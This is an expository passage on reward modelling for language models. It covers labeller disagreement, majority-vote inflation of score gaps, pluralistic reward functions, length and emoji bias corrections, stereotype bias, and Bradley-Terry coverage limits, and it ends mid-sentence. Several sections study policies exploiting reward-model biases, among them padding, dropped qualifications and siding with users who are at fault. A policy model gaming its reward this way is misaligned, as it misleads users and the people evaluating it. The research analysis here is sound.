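In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes behind two datasets that developers had usually seen only in combined form. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether their preference was slight or clear. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in ratings. They counted a pair as divided if labellers preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

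These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If each of four labellers independently had a 12% chance of picking the worse response by mistake, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. Mistakes are a less plausible explanation when labellers clearly preferred opposite responses, as they did in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes. These are the ones that affected at least 20% of divided pairs in one of the datasets:

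| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences. The categories support this only indirectly, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the labellers. Different people judged each pair, so the votes can't show whether any of them would make the same choice again. Someone skimming two long answers that differ mainly in length might choose at random.

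Reward models' gaps were only slightly smaller on divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap was 1.57 rating points on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, 1.22 on divided pairs, and 1.34 on the most divided pairs, where labellers had clear preferences in both directions. Gaps were large even on MultiPref pairs that most labellers called a tie, where scores from a released Skywork model with 27 billion parameters implied an average 76% chance that the higher-scoring response would win.

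They also tested whether small gaps identify the pairs with clear preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random divided pair ranks as more divisive than a random pair from the rest. The single-score models reached 0.40 to 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5, so a small gap did not indicate a divided vote. Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 74% of divided pairs and 73% of pairs where labellers agreed.

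### What majority voting does to the gaps

Many developers combine the votes on each pair into a single majority label before training. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A. The majority label is then A 65% of the time with three random labellers and 68% of the time with five. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns these higher rates.

| Share of people who prefer A | Gap from individual votes | Gap from majorities of three | Gap from majorities of five |
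|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 3.18 | 4.23 |

Labelling by majority vote of five people roughly doubles every gap, so dividing all gaps by one temperature would nearly undo the change. A single temperature no longer works if the number of labellers varies between prompts, as it does in HelpSteer2, because prompts with more labellers get larger gaps. The distortion grows as labellers are added, and with majorities of 101 people the gap for a 60% preference is nearly 4, although the population is as divided as before.

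Results on MultiPref fit this arithmetic. On pairs where nobody opposed the majority, Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model predicted an average win rate of 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on every vote, a drop in log odds from about 1.3 to 0.7. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 75% and 72%. Accuracy barely differed on either dataset, so someone choosing between majority labels and individual votes by accuracy alone would hardly notice the effect on the gaps.

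Keeping every vote removes the inflation, but it doesn't help a reward model identify pairs that labellers disagree on. The AUROC for identifying these pairs on MultiPref was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all votes. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so models trained on it get few examples of the pairs that should have the smallest gaps.

### Predicting a spread of scores

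A reward model can predict how widely people's opinions of a response vary as well as their average. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% vote requires the fraction to be 0.25. Means 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1 satisfy this, and so do means 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10. One pair's votes can't separate these possibilities, so the model has to learn the spread from many pairs. A highly divisive response, for example, wins close to half of its comparisons against good and bad opponents alike. Unlike uncertainty from missing data, this spread doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

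Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They combined the two halves and hid which instruction applied. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict without using the instructions.

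The reward models then ranked pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. One response in each pair was safe and the other complied with the jailbreak. The cautious versions of the models ranked responses by the first percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. The categorical model predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values.

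| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

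The benefit came entirely from the caution. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both new models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did. The test also examined only the reward model's choices, not a policy trained on them. Caution suits this dataset because a low score from one group of labellers often means that a response is harmful. In creative writing, the same rule would penalise a poem that some readers dislike. The rule wouldn't help the low-income students either, because the lowest value anyone gives is 2 for both the essay tips and the grant information.

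Zhang and colleagues added preference strength to the training. Their model treats a difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and a larger one as a clear preference. These thresholds give the spread a fixed unit, which wins and losses alone can't provide. AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy as ordinary models. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 0.65. These methods detect disagreement better than single scores do, but still weakly, and they need several graded judgements per pair or several ratings per response. The main objection is that the predicted spread mixes differences in values with careless or difficult judgements.

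Such a detector can still help find examples for people to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some language models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the responses that complied. They didn't report how common such cases were among the other prompts, so it's hard to say how much the ranking helped.

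### Several reward functions in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a set of weighted reward functions, each of which favours the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions favouring each one matches the share of the population that prefers it. For the two college answers, three of five equally weighted functions would favour the essay tips and two the grant information. The developer then trains one policy per function. A chatbot could show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

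The set can be small, however large the population of labellers is. If $k$ functions match the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen labellers, the expected squared error in the vote share is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof shows that a good set exists but doesn't give a way to build one, because nobody can observe a labeller's full preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt.

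Halpern and colleagues train the first function on vote shares, then train each new one on the errors that remain and readjust the weights. They tested this on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. One dataset used scores from models instead of people. Two to four functions often matched held-out votes better than any single function could, and the benefit levelled off at around six.

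The single function is at a serious disadvantage in this comparison, though, because only which response it scores higher counts, not the size of the gap. On a 60/40 pair, a function that scores A higher predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary reward model with a gap of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a set of functions predicts votes better than one calibrated model. The comparison makes more sense for heavily optimised policies, which almost always write the higher-scoring response, so the minority almost never gets the one it prefers.

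The method needs pairs with several votes, but it doesn't require a record of who cast them. This protects labellers' privacy, but it also means the functions needn't correspond to real people. Suppose half the labellers prefer the short answer on each of two prompts. They could be the same people both times, or each labeller could prefer the short answer on one prompt and the long answer on the other. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so a calibrated set may include functions that combine preferences no labeller holds together. In Halpern and colleagues' tests, the functions ranked responses differently from each other, but training errors could also cause that.

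A bigger problem is that pairwise calibration reproduces labellers' mistakes as well as their values. If 30% of labellers overlook an error in a proof, reward functions with 30% of the weight will prefer the flawed proof. A developer first has to decide which disagreements the reward functions should represent. Halpern and colleagues also say that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested or sensitive topics.

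### Adding information about strength

ResponseRank keeps one score and can use other signs of a strong preference besides a fast response. For two comparisons with gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, of which the first seems to involve the stronger preference, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. The product is large when both gaps are positive and the first is larger. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

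Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, with 30 training runs each. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four labellers agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using labellers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because they included the time labellers spent filling in categories and justifications.

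When it used agreement, the method matched the final Bradley-Terry accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four votes, and a developer could instead spend the same budget on single votes for four times as many pairs. A more basic problem is that agreement doesn't measure how strongly each labeller prefers an answer. The college answers split the vote 60/40, so they would rank as a weak preference even though the minority cares a great deal. Asking labellers how strongly they prefer an answer addresses this directly, but people use words like "slightly" differently, and their stated strengths produced little improvement.

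Kaufmann and colleagues also propose correlating the sizes of a model's score gaps with the true differences in value to measure whether it has learned preference strength. This requires knowing the true values, so an exact test is only possible in simulations. The correlation also ignores overall scale, so gaps that were all ten times the true differences would correlate perfectly but predict the wrong preference rates.

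Margins, as in Llama 2, are a simpler way to account for preference strength. The loss for one comparison becomes $-\log\sigma(\text{gap}-m)$, so a larger $m$ requires a larger gap to reach the same loss. The margin changes what a gap means. If the vote is 60/40 and every comparison has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.73, compared with 0.41 without a margin. The logistic function converts 0.73 to 67% rather than 60%, so the developer would have to recalibrate the gaps before using them to predict votes.

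*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cost of collecting strength labels by computing the margin from the model itself. Its reward model is for chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities, and the margin is larger when the underlying language model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry in ranking preferences, but the full method also adds training examples that the model helped to select, which may account for some of the gain. Because the margin uses no extra human labels, it adds no evidence about how strongly people prefer the chosen response. As written, the formula also adds up the loss over all the words in a response, so a long rejected response can get a large margin merely because it is long.

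## Systematic bias in preference labels

Collecting more votes averages out individual labellers' mistakes, but not a tendency that most labellers share. If people tend to pick the longer of two answers, or the one with headings, a reward model trained on their choices scores answers higher for length and headings.

Write each score as the response's quality $q$ plus a bias $b$, the points it earns for features that sway labellers but that they would not, on reflection, count as quality. The score gap is then

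$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\big[q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)\big]+\big[b(x,y_1)-b(x,y_2)\big]$$

Suppose each extra 100 words in an answer adds 0.4 to the log odds that labellers choose it, regardless of content. Pairs of answers can then have the same score gap for different reasons.

| Higher-scored answer | Quality difference | Bias difference | Score gap | Labellers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the other | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
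| 200 words longer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 300 words longer | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 73% |

This reward model is perfectly calibrated, even if a tester groups the pairs by difference in length. Yet the same score gap means a clear improvement in the top row and a slight decline in the bottom row. A calibration test can't detect this problem because it compares the gaps with choices that have the same bias. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the bias. With $\beta=0.1$, 100 extra words of padding multiply the optimal policy's odds of writing a response by about 55, relative to the reference policy.

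Votes determine only the sum of the two differences, so separating them takes an assumption or a measurement from outside the votes.

### Subtracting what length explains

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct the scores of a finished reward model without new labels or retraining. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length and changes gradually with it. They also assume that quality is independent of length, so responses of different lengths are equally good on average. Under these assumptions, any trend in the scores as responses get longer must be bias.

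Local regression estimates this trend. To find the typical score of a 1,500-character response, the method takes the scored responses closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a straight line to their scores. The line's value at 1,500 characters is the estimate. The method then gives less weight to responses far from the fit and repeats the calculation. Doing this at every length $\ell$ produces a curve $\hat r(\ell)$, and the corrected gap is

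$$\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(\ell_1)-\hat r(\ell_2)\big]$$

Suppose a 1,500-character answer scores 2.4 and a 900-character answer scores 1.6, while typical scores at these lengths are 2.0 and 1.0. The longer answer is 0.4 above the typical score for its length, and the shorter one is 0.6 above. Adjusting for length therefore changes the gap from 0.8 to −0.2, and the shorter answer ranks higher.

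A cruder correction subtracts a flat 0.001 points per character. That takes 0.6 points from the gap in this example, which is a lot for a reward model whose scores run from −4 to 4. It has almost no effect on Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores extend hundreds of points on either side of zero. The regression avoids this problem because it estimates the trend in each reward model's own units.

Huang and colleagues report that applying the flat penalty and then the regression raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. The score is average accuracy over four categories of response pairs. The regression alone gained 2.93 points and the penalty alone 2.18. The combination lowered four models' scores, by about a point at most.

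In RewardBench, however, the shorter response is the correct one 60% of the time, and 90% of the time in the hardest chat category. Some of the gain may therefore come from shifting the reward models toward shorter responses to match the benchmark. Subtracting 1.4 times the curve left most of the models favouring short responses and raised the regression's average gain from 2.93 to 3.14.

Other tests depend less on this quirk. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank language models by their answers to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. They also measured how much a language model's win rate changed when they told it to answer briefly or at length. This sensitivity was 21 to 38% with the original scores and 9 to 12% after the regression.

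They then trained two language models with DPO, labelling the training pairs with original or corrected scores from two reward models. Models trained with corrected scores wrote responses 15 to 24% shorter than those trained with original scores, and their AlpacaEval win rates were 7 to 10 points higher. Those win rates are adjusted for length, which favours a correction of this kind. Models trained with corrected scores also scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, although every trained model did worse than before DPO.

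### When longer answers are better

The method removes real quality differences from the scores wherever quality grows with length. Suppose an extra 1,000 characters in a proof typically adds 0.6 to the score because longer proofs include more of the necessary steps, and another 0.4 because labellers like length. The curve then rises by 1.0 per 1,000 characters, and subtracting it leaves complete and incomplete proofs with equal scores on average.

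Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for a particular set of instructions, and let the user multiply the curve by a constant before subtracting it. A constant of 0.4 would be right for the proofs. But the user can't determine this value from the scores alone, and the same constant would leave too much bias in answers to simple factual questions.

Fitting one curve of score against length across all prompts creates a separate problem, because score levels differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose coding prompts get long answers and the reward model lowers the score of every answer to them by the same amount. The curve may then fall with length even if longer answers score higher within each prompt. Subtracting a falling curve raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones, which strengthens the length bias.

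The pooled correlation between length and score can therefore be close to zero while the scores within prompts are still biased. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they re-tested the method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four state-of-the-art models ended up favouring shorter responses, three of them by more than their original correlation with length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer responses, and the same four did so more strongly than before.

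Compared with the original scores, using the corrected scores for best-of-N selection lowered the AlpacaEval win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. It also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points in one case. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve would remove the effect of offsets, but every kind of prompt would still get the same curve.

### Overrated source models

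Researchers can correct for length only if they already suspect that it biases scores. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for language models whose responses get reward-model scores that are too high overall. The paper compares many language models' average reward-model scores on AlpacaEval with their ratings on Chatbot Arena. The two correlated strongly for all five reward models tested, but a few language models scored higher than others with much better ratings. The most overrated was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, fine-tuned with SimPO, a preference optimisation method. The other overrated models had also undergone preference optimisation, which may have taught them habits that raise reward-model scores.

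The correction starts from the Arena's Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The expected win rate of an overrated model $O$ against a reference model $R$ is

$$P(O \text{ beats } R)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate. Zhu, Tan and colleagues put the score gaps between the two models' responses through the logistic function and average the results to get the reward model's predicted win rate. They then look for a single offset which, added to all of the overrated model's scores, makes the two win rates agree. Finally, they label about 20,000 response pairs with the shifted scores and fine-tune the reward model on these labels.

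Suppose the two models have equal Elo ratings, and the overrated one leads by 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5 points on four prompts. Its predicted win rate is 65%. Subtracting one point from each gap leaves 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which lowers the predicted win rate to 50%, as equal ratings require. Only the pair with the 0.5-point lead changes its winner. But the overrated model may have given the better answer there and earned its 3.5-point lead elsewhere with bold type and emojis. The ratings can't rule this out, because they determine how often the model should win but not on which prompts.

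The method nonetheless improved results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that Zhu, Tan and colleagues did not use to fit the offset. A Skywork reward model's average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and its accuracy on chat rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Fine-tuning on labels from the original scores raised the average only to 70.0%, so the gain came from the offset, not the extra training. The five reward models gained 0.74 points on average, and the one that had overrated the SimPO model least got slightly worse.

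A single offset is too simple because the amount of overrating depends on the prompt. Zhu, Tan and colleagues measured the mismatch between predicted and expected win rates on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning and 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt raised the RM-Bench average by another 0.9 points.

### Is Chatbot Arena unbiased?

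Arena ratings come from people's votes, so they can contain the biases that the method is supposed to remove. Huang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that they do. They compared reward models' rankings of language models with the ordinary Arena ranking and with a version statistically adjusted for response length. For all eight reward models, the ranking from the original scores was closer to the ordinary Arena ranking, while the ranking after length was regressed out of the scores was closer to the adjusted one. With the reward model FsfairX, for example, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.906 with the ordinary Arena ranking and 0.869 with the adjusted one. After the regression, the correlations were 0.951 and 0.961. The most likely explanation is that Arena voters and reward models share a preference for length, in which case matching the ordinary ratings would preserve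 that preference.

The training labels in *CHARM* fit this explanation. The preferred responses were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones under the original scores and 6% longer under the shifted scores. This is weak evidence, since the two language models may write answers of similar length.

Emoji use changed much more. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones with the original scores, but only 0.6 times as often with the shifted scores, so the correction turned a strong preference for emojis into an aversion. If emojis are typical of the overrated model, the reward model may learn to penalise them as a sign that a response came from that model, even in a friendly message that suits them.

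### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

Length, emojis and a language model's habitual style are all visible without the prompt. One way to measure their combined effect is to score the same two responses under many unrelated prompts $x'$ and average the gaps:

$$g_{\text{free}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)\big]$$

Any offset that a prompt adds to both responses' scores cancels in this prompt-free gap. Subtracting the prompt-free gap from the ordinary gap leaves the part that depends on what the user asked. For example, if one bread recipe outscores another by 1.5 points when the prompt asks for a recipe, and by an average of 1.2 points when the prompts are questions about tax and chemistry, only 0.3 points of the gap depend on the request.

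A large prompt-free gap is a reason to inspect a pair, but it is not necessarily an error. Clear writing and correct arithmetic improve an answer to almost any question, so subtracting the whole prompt-free gap would discard real quality along with bias. Some biases also depend on the prompt. For example, a reader must know the user's opinion to recognise that a response flatters them by agreeing with it. A recipe offered in reply to a tax question is also unlike anything in ordinary training data, so its score may be unreliable.

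### From one bias to another

Removing one bias from the reward model can push the policy toward another, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. It can happen because biases are correlated. For example, qualifications such as "this may not apply to you" make a response longer, so penalising length also discourages them. If the reward model already favours confident answers, the length penalty further increases the reward for leaving qualifications out.

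To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
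| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form factual answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and the tendency to give in when a user disagrees didn't appear to change either. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

It is less certain whether a shift toward confidence caused the damage. Shorter answers leave less room to work toward a fact, which could lower accuracy even if confidence had no effect on the reward. The researchers also chose the penalties instead of estimating how much length raises this reward model's scores, so the larger penalties may have been too strong. A test that held length constant and varied only the reward for confidence would help separate these explanations.

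Penalising length may also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would tend to favour them. When the researchers instead asked the models for a one-word verdict, they found no reliable connection between the verdict and length.

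Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss the substitution of one bias for another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four hypothetical cases that share the same reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in the reference policy. Every statistic computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the true quality of each response is known. After optimisation, however, one policy improves without a new bias, one improves but acquires a new bias, one acquires a new bias without improving, and one gets worse without a new bias. The test set can't distinguish these cases because each policy writes different responses after optimisation.

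They recommend testing a correction with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, on at least two reference policies, and measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the responses. None of the 30 bias-correction papers they reviewed reports enough to rule out a substitution. Even their test can detect a shift only toward features that someone thought to measure.

### Social bias

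Reward models also learn social stereotypes, and a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model avoids them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. A Skywork reward model preferred the stereotype in 51% of pairs overall, nearly an even split, but in 64% of pairs about gender, 58% about professions, 43% about race and 40% about religion (an uncertain figure, based on only 78 pairs). Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

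Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared these preferences with RewardBench scores for 24 models. Higher-scoring models were better at recognising safe and ethical responses, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often. The correlation for gender stereotypes was −0.37 and not statistically significant. The results for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models, so they don't show that improving a given model's benchmark score would make it less biased.

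Avoiding stereotypes can lead a reward model to favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly among the five models that the researchers studied in detail, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, this fell to 13%, and the model no longer favoured anti-stereotypes overall. Because one added instruction can change the results this much, testing with a single prompt format gives a poor estimate of a reward model's bias.

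### Comparing gaps from different reward models

Comparing bias between two reward models requires a common unit. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored sentences about 60 occupations with "he" and with "she". The average size of the gap for an occupation was 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 points for ArmoRM-8B. The two models' points are different units, so the ratio of these gaps doesn't measure their relative bias. The researchers therefore compare models by how often each pronoun wins. This removes the units but also the size of the preference, so a model that favours "he" slightly in every sentence looks more biased than one that favours it strongly in most.

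Score gaps from two well-fitted Bradley-Terry models would both be log odds, but ArmoRM learned from ratings and Eurus used a modified training objective. Fitting a temperature to each model on the same held-out votes would convert both sets of gaps to log odds. If the temperatures were, say, 300 for Eurus and 0.01 for ArmoRM, the pronoun gaps would become 0.09 and 0.2, and ArmoRM would be the more biased model. The votes should include pairs that differ only in a pronoun, because a temperature fitted to ordinary chat may be wrong for them.

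## Coverage: how the sampled comparisons shape the scores

Two reward models can learn from the same labellers and still rank the same responses differently because they learned from different pairs. One possible reason is that the data contain too few comparisons to determine some score gaps, which more comparisons of the right kind would fix. The other is that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, so no set of scores can reproduce the labellers' preferences. The best fit then depends on which pairs the developer sampled, however many votes there are.

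### Scores that depend on the pairs

Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. In log odds, these rates are 2.20, 2.20 and 0.41. In a Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Since 2.20 plus 2.20 is not 0.41, the model can match at most two of the three rates, and which two depends on the data.

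| Pairs in the training data | A over B | B over C | A over C | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 90% | 90% | 98.8% | A, B, C |
| A–B and A–C | 90% | 14% | 60% | A, C, B |
| B–C and A–C | 14% | 90% | 60% | B, A, C |
| All three, equally often | 68% | 68% | 82% | A, B, C |

A model trained on A–B and A–C comparisons ranks C above B, although labellers prefer B to C nine times out of ten. A model trained on B–C and A–C comparisons ranks B first, so best-of-N would choose B over A. Each of the first three models fits its training votes exactly, so it would look perfectly calibrated when tested on new votes for the same pairs.

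Labellers who each had a fixed ranking couldn't produce these rates. At most 10% would place B above A and at most 10% would place C above B, so at least 80% would prefer A to C. The rates could arise if A and C differ so much in length and format that labellers struggle to compare them and often guess.

Developers rarely choose pairs by hand. They usually let a policy write the responses, so the policy decides how often each pair occurs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the case in which both responses in a pair come from the same policy $\pi$ and the number of votes is unlimited. They prove that the best Bradley-Terry scores satisfy

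$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big]$$

for every response $y$ that the policy can write. The left side is the response's true average win rate against the policy, and the right side is the win rate that the scores predict. The proof is short. The slope of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is proportional to the difference between the two sides, and at the minimum the slope is zero. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, but it can get every individual pair wrong. If the policy writes all responses equally often, this reduces to the Borda-count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

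To see how much the policy matters, suppose it writes one of the three responses 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

| Response written 90% of the time | A over B | B over C | A over C | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 22% | 64% | A, C, B |
| B | 88% | 88% | 98% | A, B, C |
| C | 22% | 86% | 64% | B, A, C |

Comparisons sampled from a weak policy that mostly writes C give a reward model that ranks B first. After training has moved the policy to B, fresh comparisons give a reward model that ranks A first, even though the labellers' preferences haven't changed. Munos and colleagues prove that if Bradley-Terry scores fitted to one policy's responses get any pair wrong, then some other policy that writes the same responses with different frequencies leads to different score gaps. They conclude that a developer who alternates between collecting comparisons and training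 the policy has to relearn the reward model in each round.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that, in the classical theory, maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theory gives no such guarantee here. It is less clear how badly real preferences violate the model. Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes found real but small inconsistencies, which suggests that the example above is extreme. But those votes compare whole language models across many prompts, and averaging over the prompts could hide larger inconsistencies between individual responses.

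### Preferences without scores

Munos and colleagues propose replacing scores with a model that reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which response people prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, such a model learns the rates 90%, 90% and 60% no matter how often each pair occurs in the data, because it doesn't assume that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on pairs that the developer rarely sampled.

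The price is that a response no longer has a score. A developer can't compare it with a fixed threshold or pool it with responses to other prompts. Comparing all pairs among 16 candidates takes 120 predictions instead of 16 scores, and there may be no winner. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who value three responses as follows:

| Response | First person | Second person | Third person |
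|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two out of three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1.

Their method handles this by training the policy toward a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-person example, that policy writes each response a third of the time. In the example with A, B and C, it always writes A, because A beats B and C.

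They tested the method on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to a policy trained on an ordinary reward model in 60% of comparisons. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison, since the two policies learned from different preference models, and the quality of those models also affects the result.

### Directions that the comparisons never varied

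Now suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is right and the only problem is a shortage of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues work out how accurately comparisons determine the weights of a linear score, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features. Their analysis centres on the covariance matrix of these differences,

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

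which records how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. Let $e=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ be the error in the fitted weights. The matrix defines a way to measure the size of this error:

$$\|e\|_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{e^{\top}\Sigma\, e}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e\cdot z_i)^2}$$

Since $e\cdot z_i$ is the error in the score gap of pair $i$, this norm is simply the root-mean-square error in the gaps over the training pairs. Leaving out a small regularisation term, Zhu and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

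$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks quickly as the largest possible score gap grows, because near-unanimous votes carry little information about the exact size of a gap. At a gap of 5, labellers pick the lower-scored response in only 0.7% of votes, so it takes many votes to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

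The bound limits the error in the gaps between responses like those in the data, but it may allow much larger errors elsewhere. Suppose 99% of the pairs differ only in whether a response cites a source, and 1% differ only in whether it contains a joke. If the root-mean-square error over all pairs is 0.1, the weight for a source can be off by at most about 0.1, but the weight for a joke can be off by as much as 1. If the responses in every pair match in whether they contain a joke, the weight for a joke doesn't affect this error and could have any value, however many comparisons about sources are added.

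For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the two parts separate neatly:

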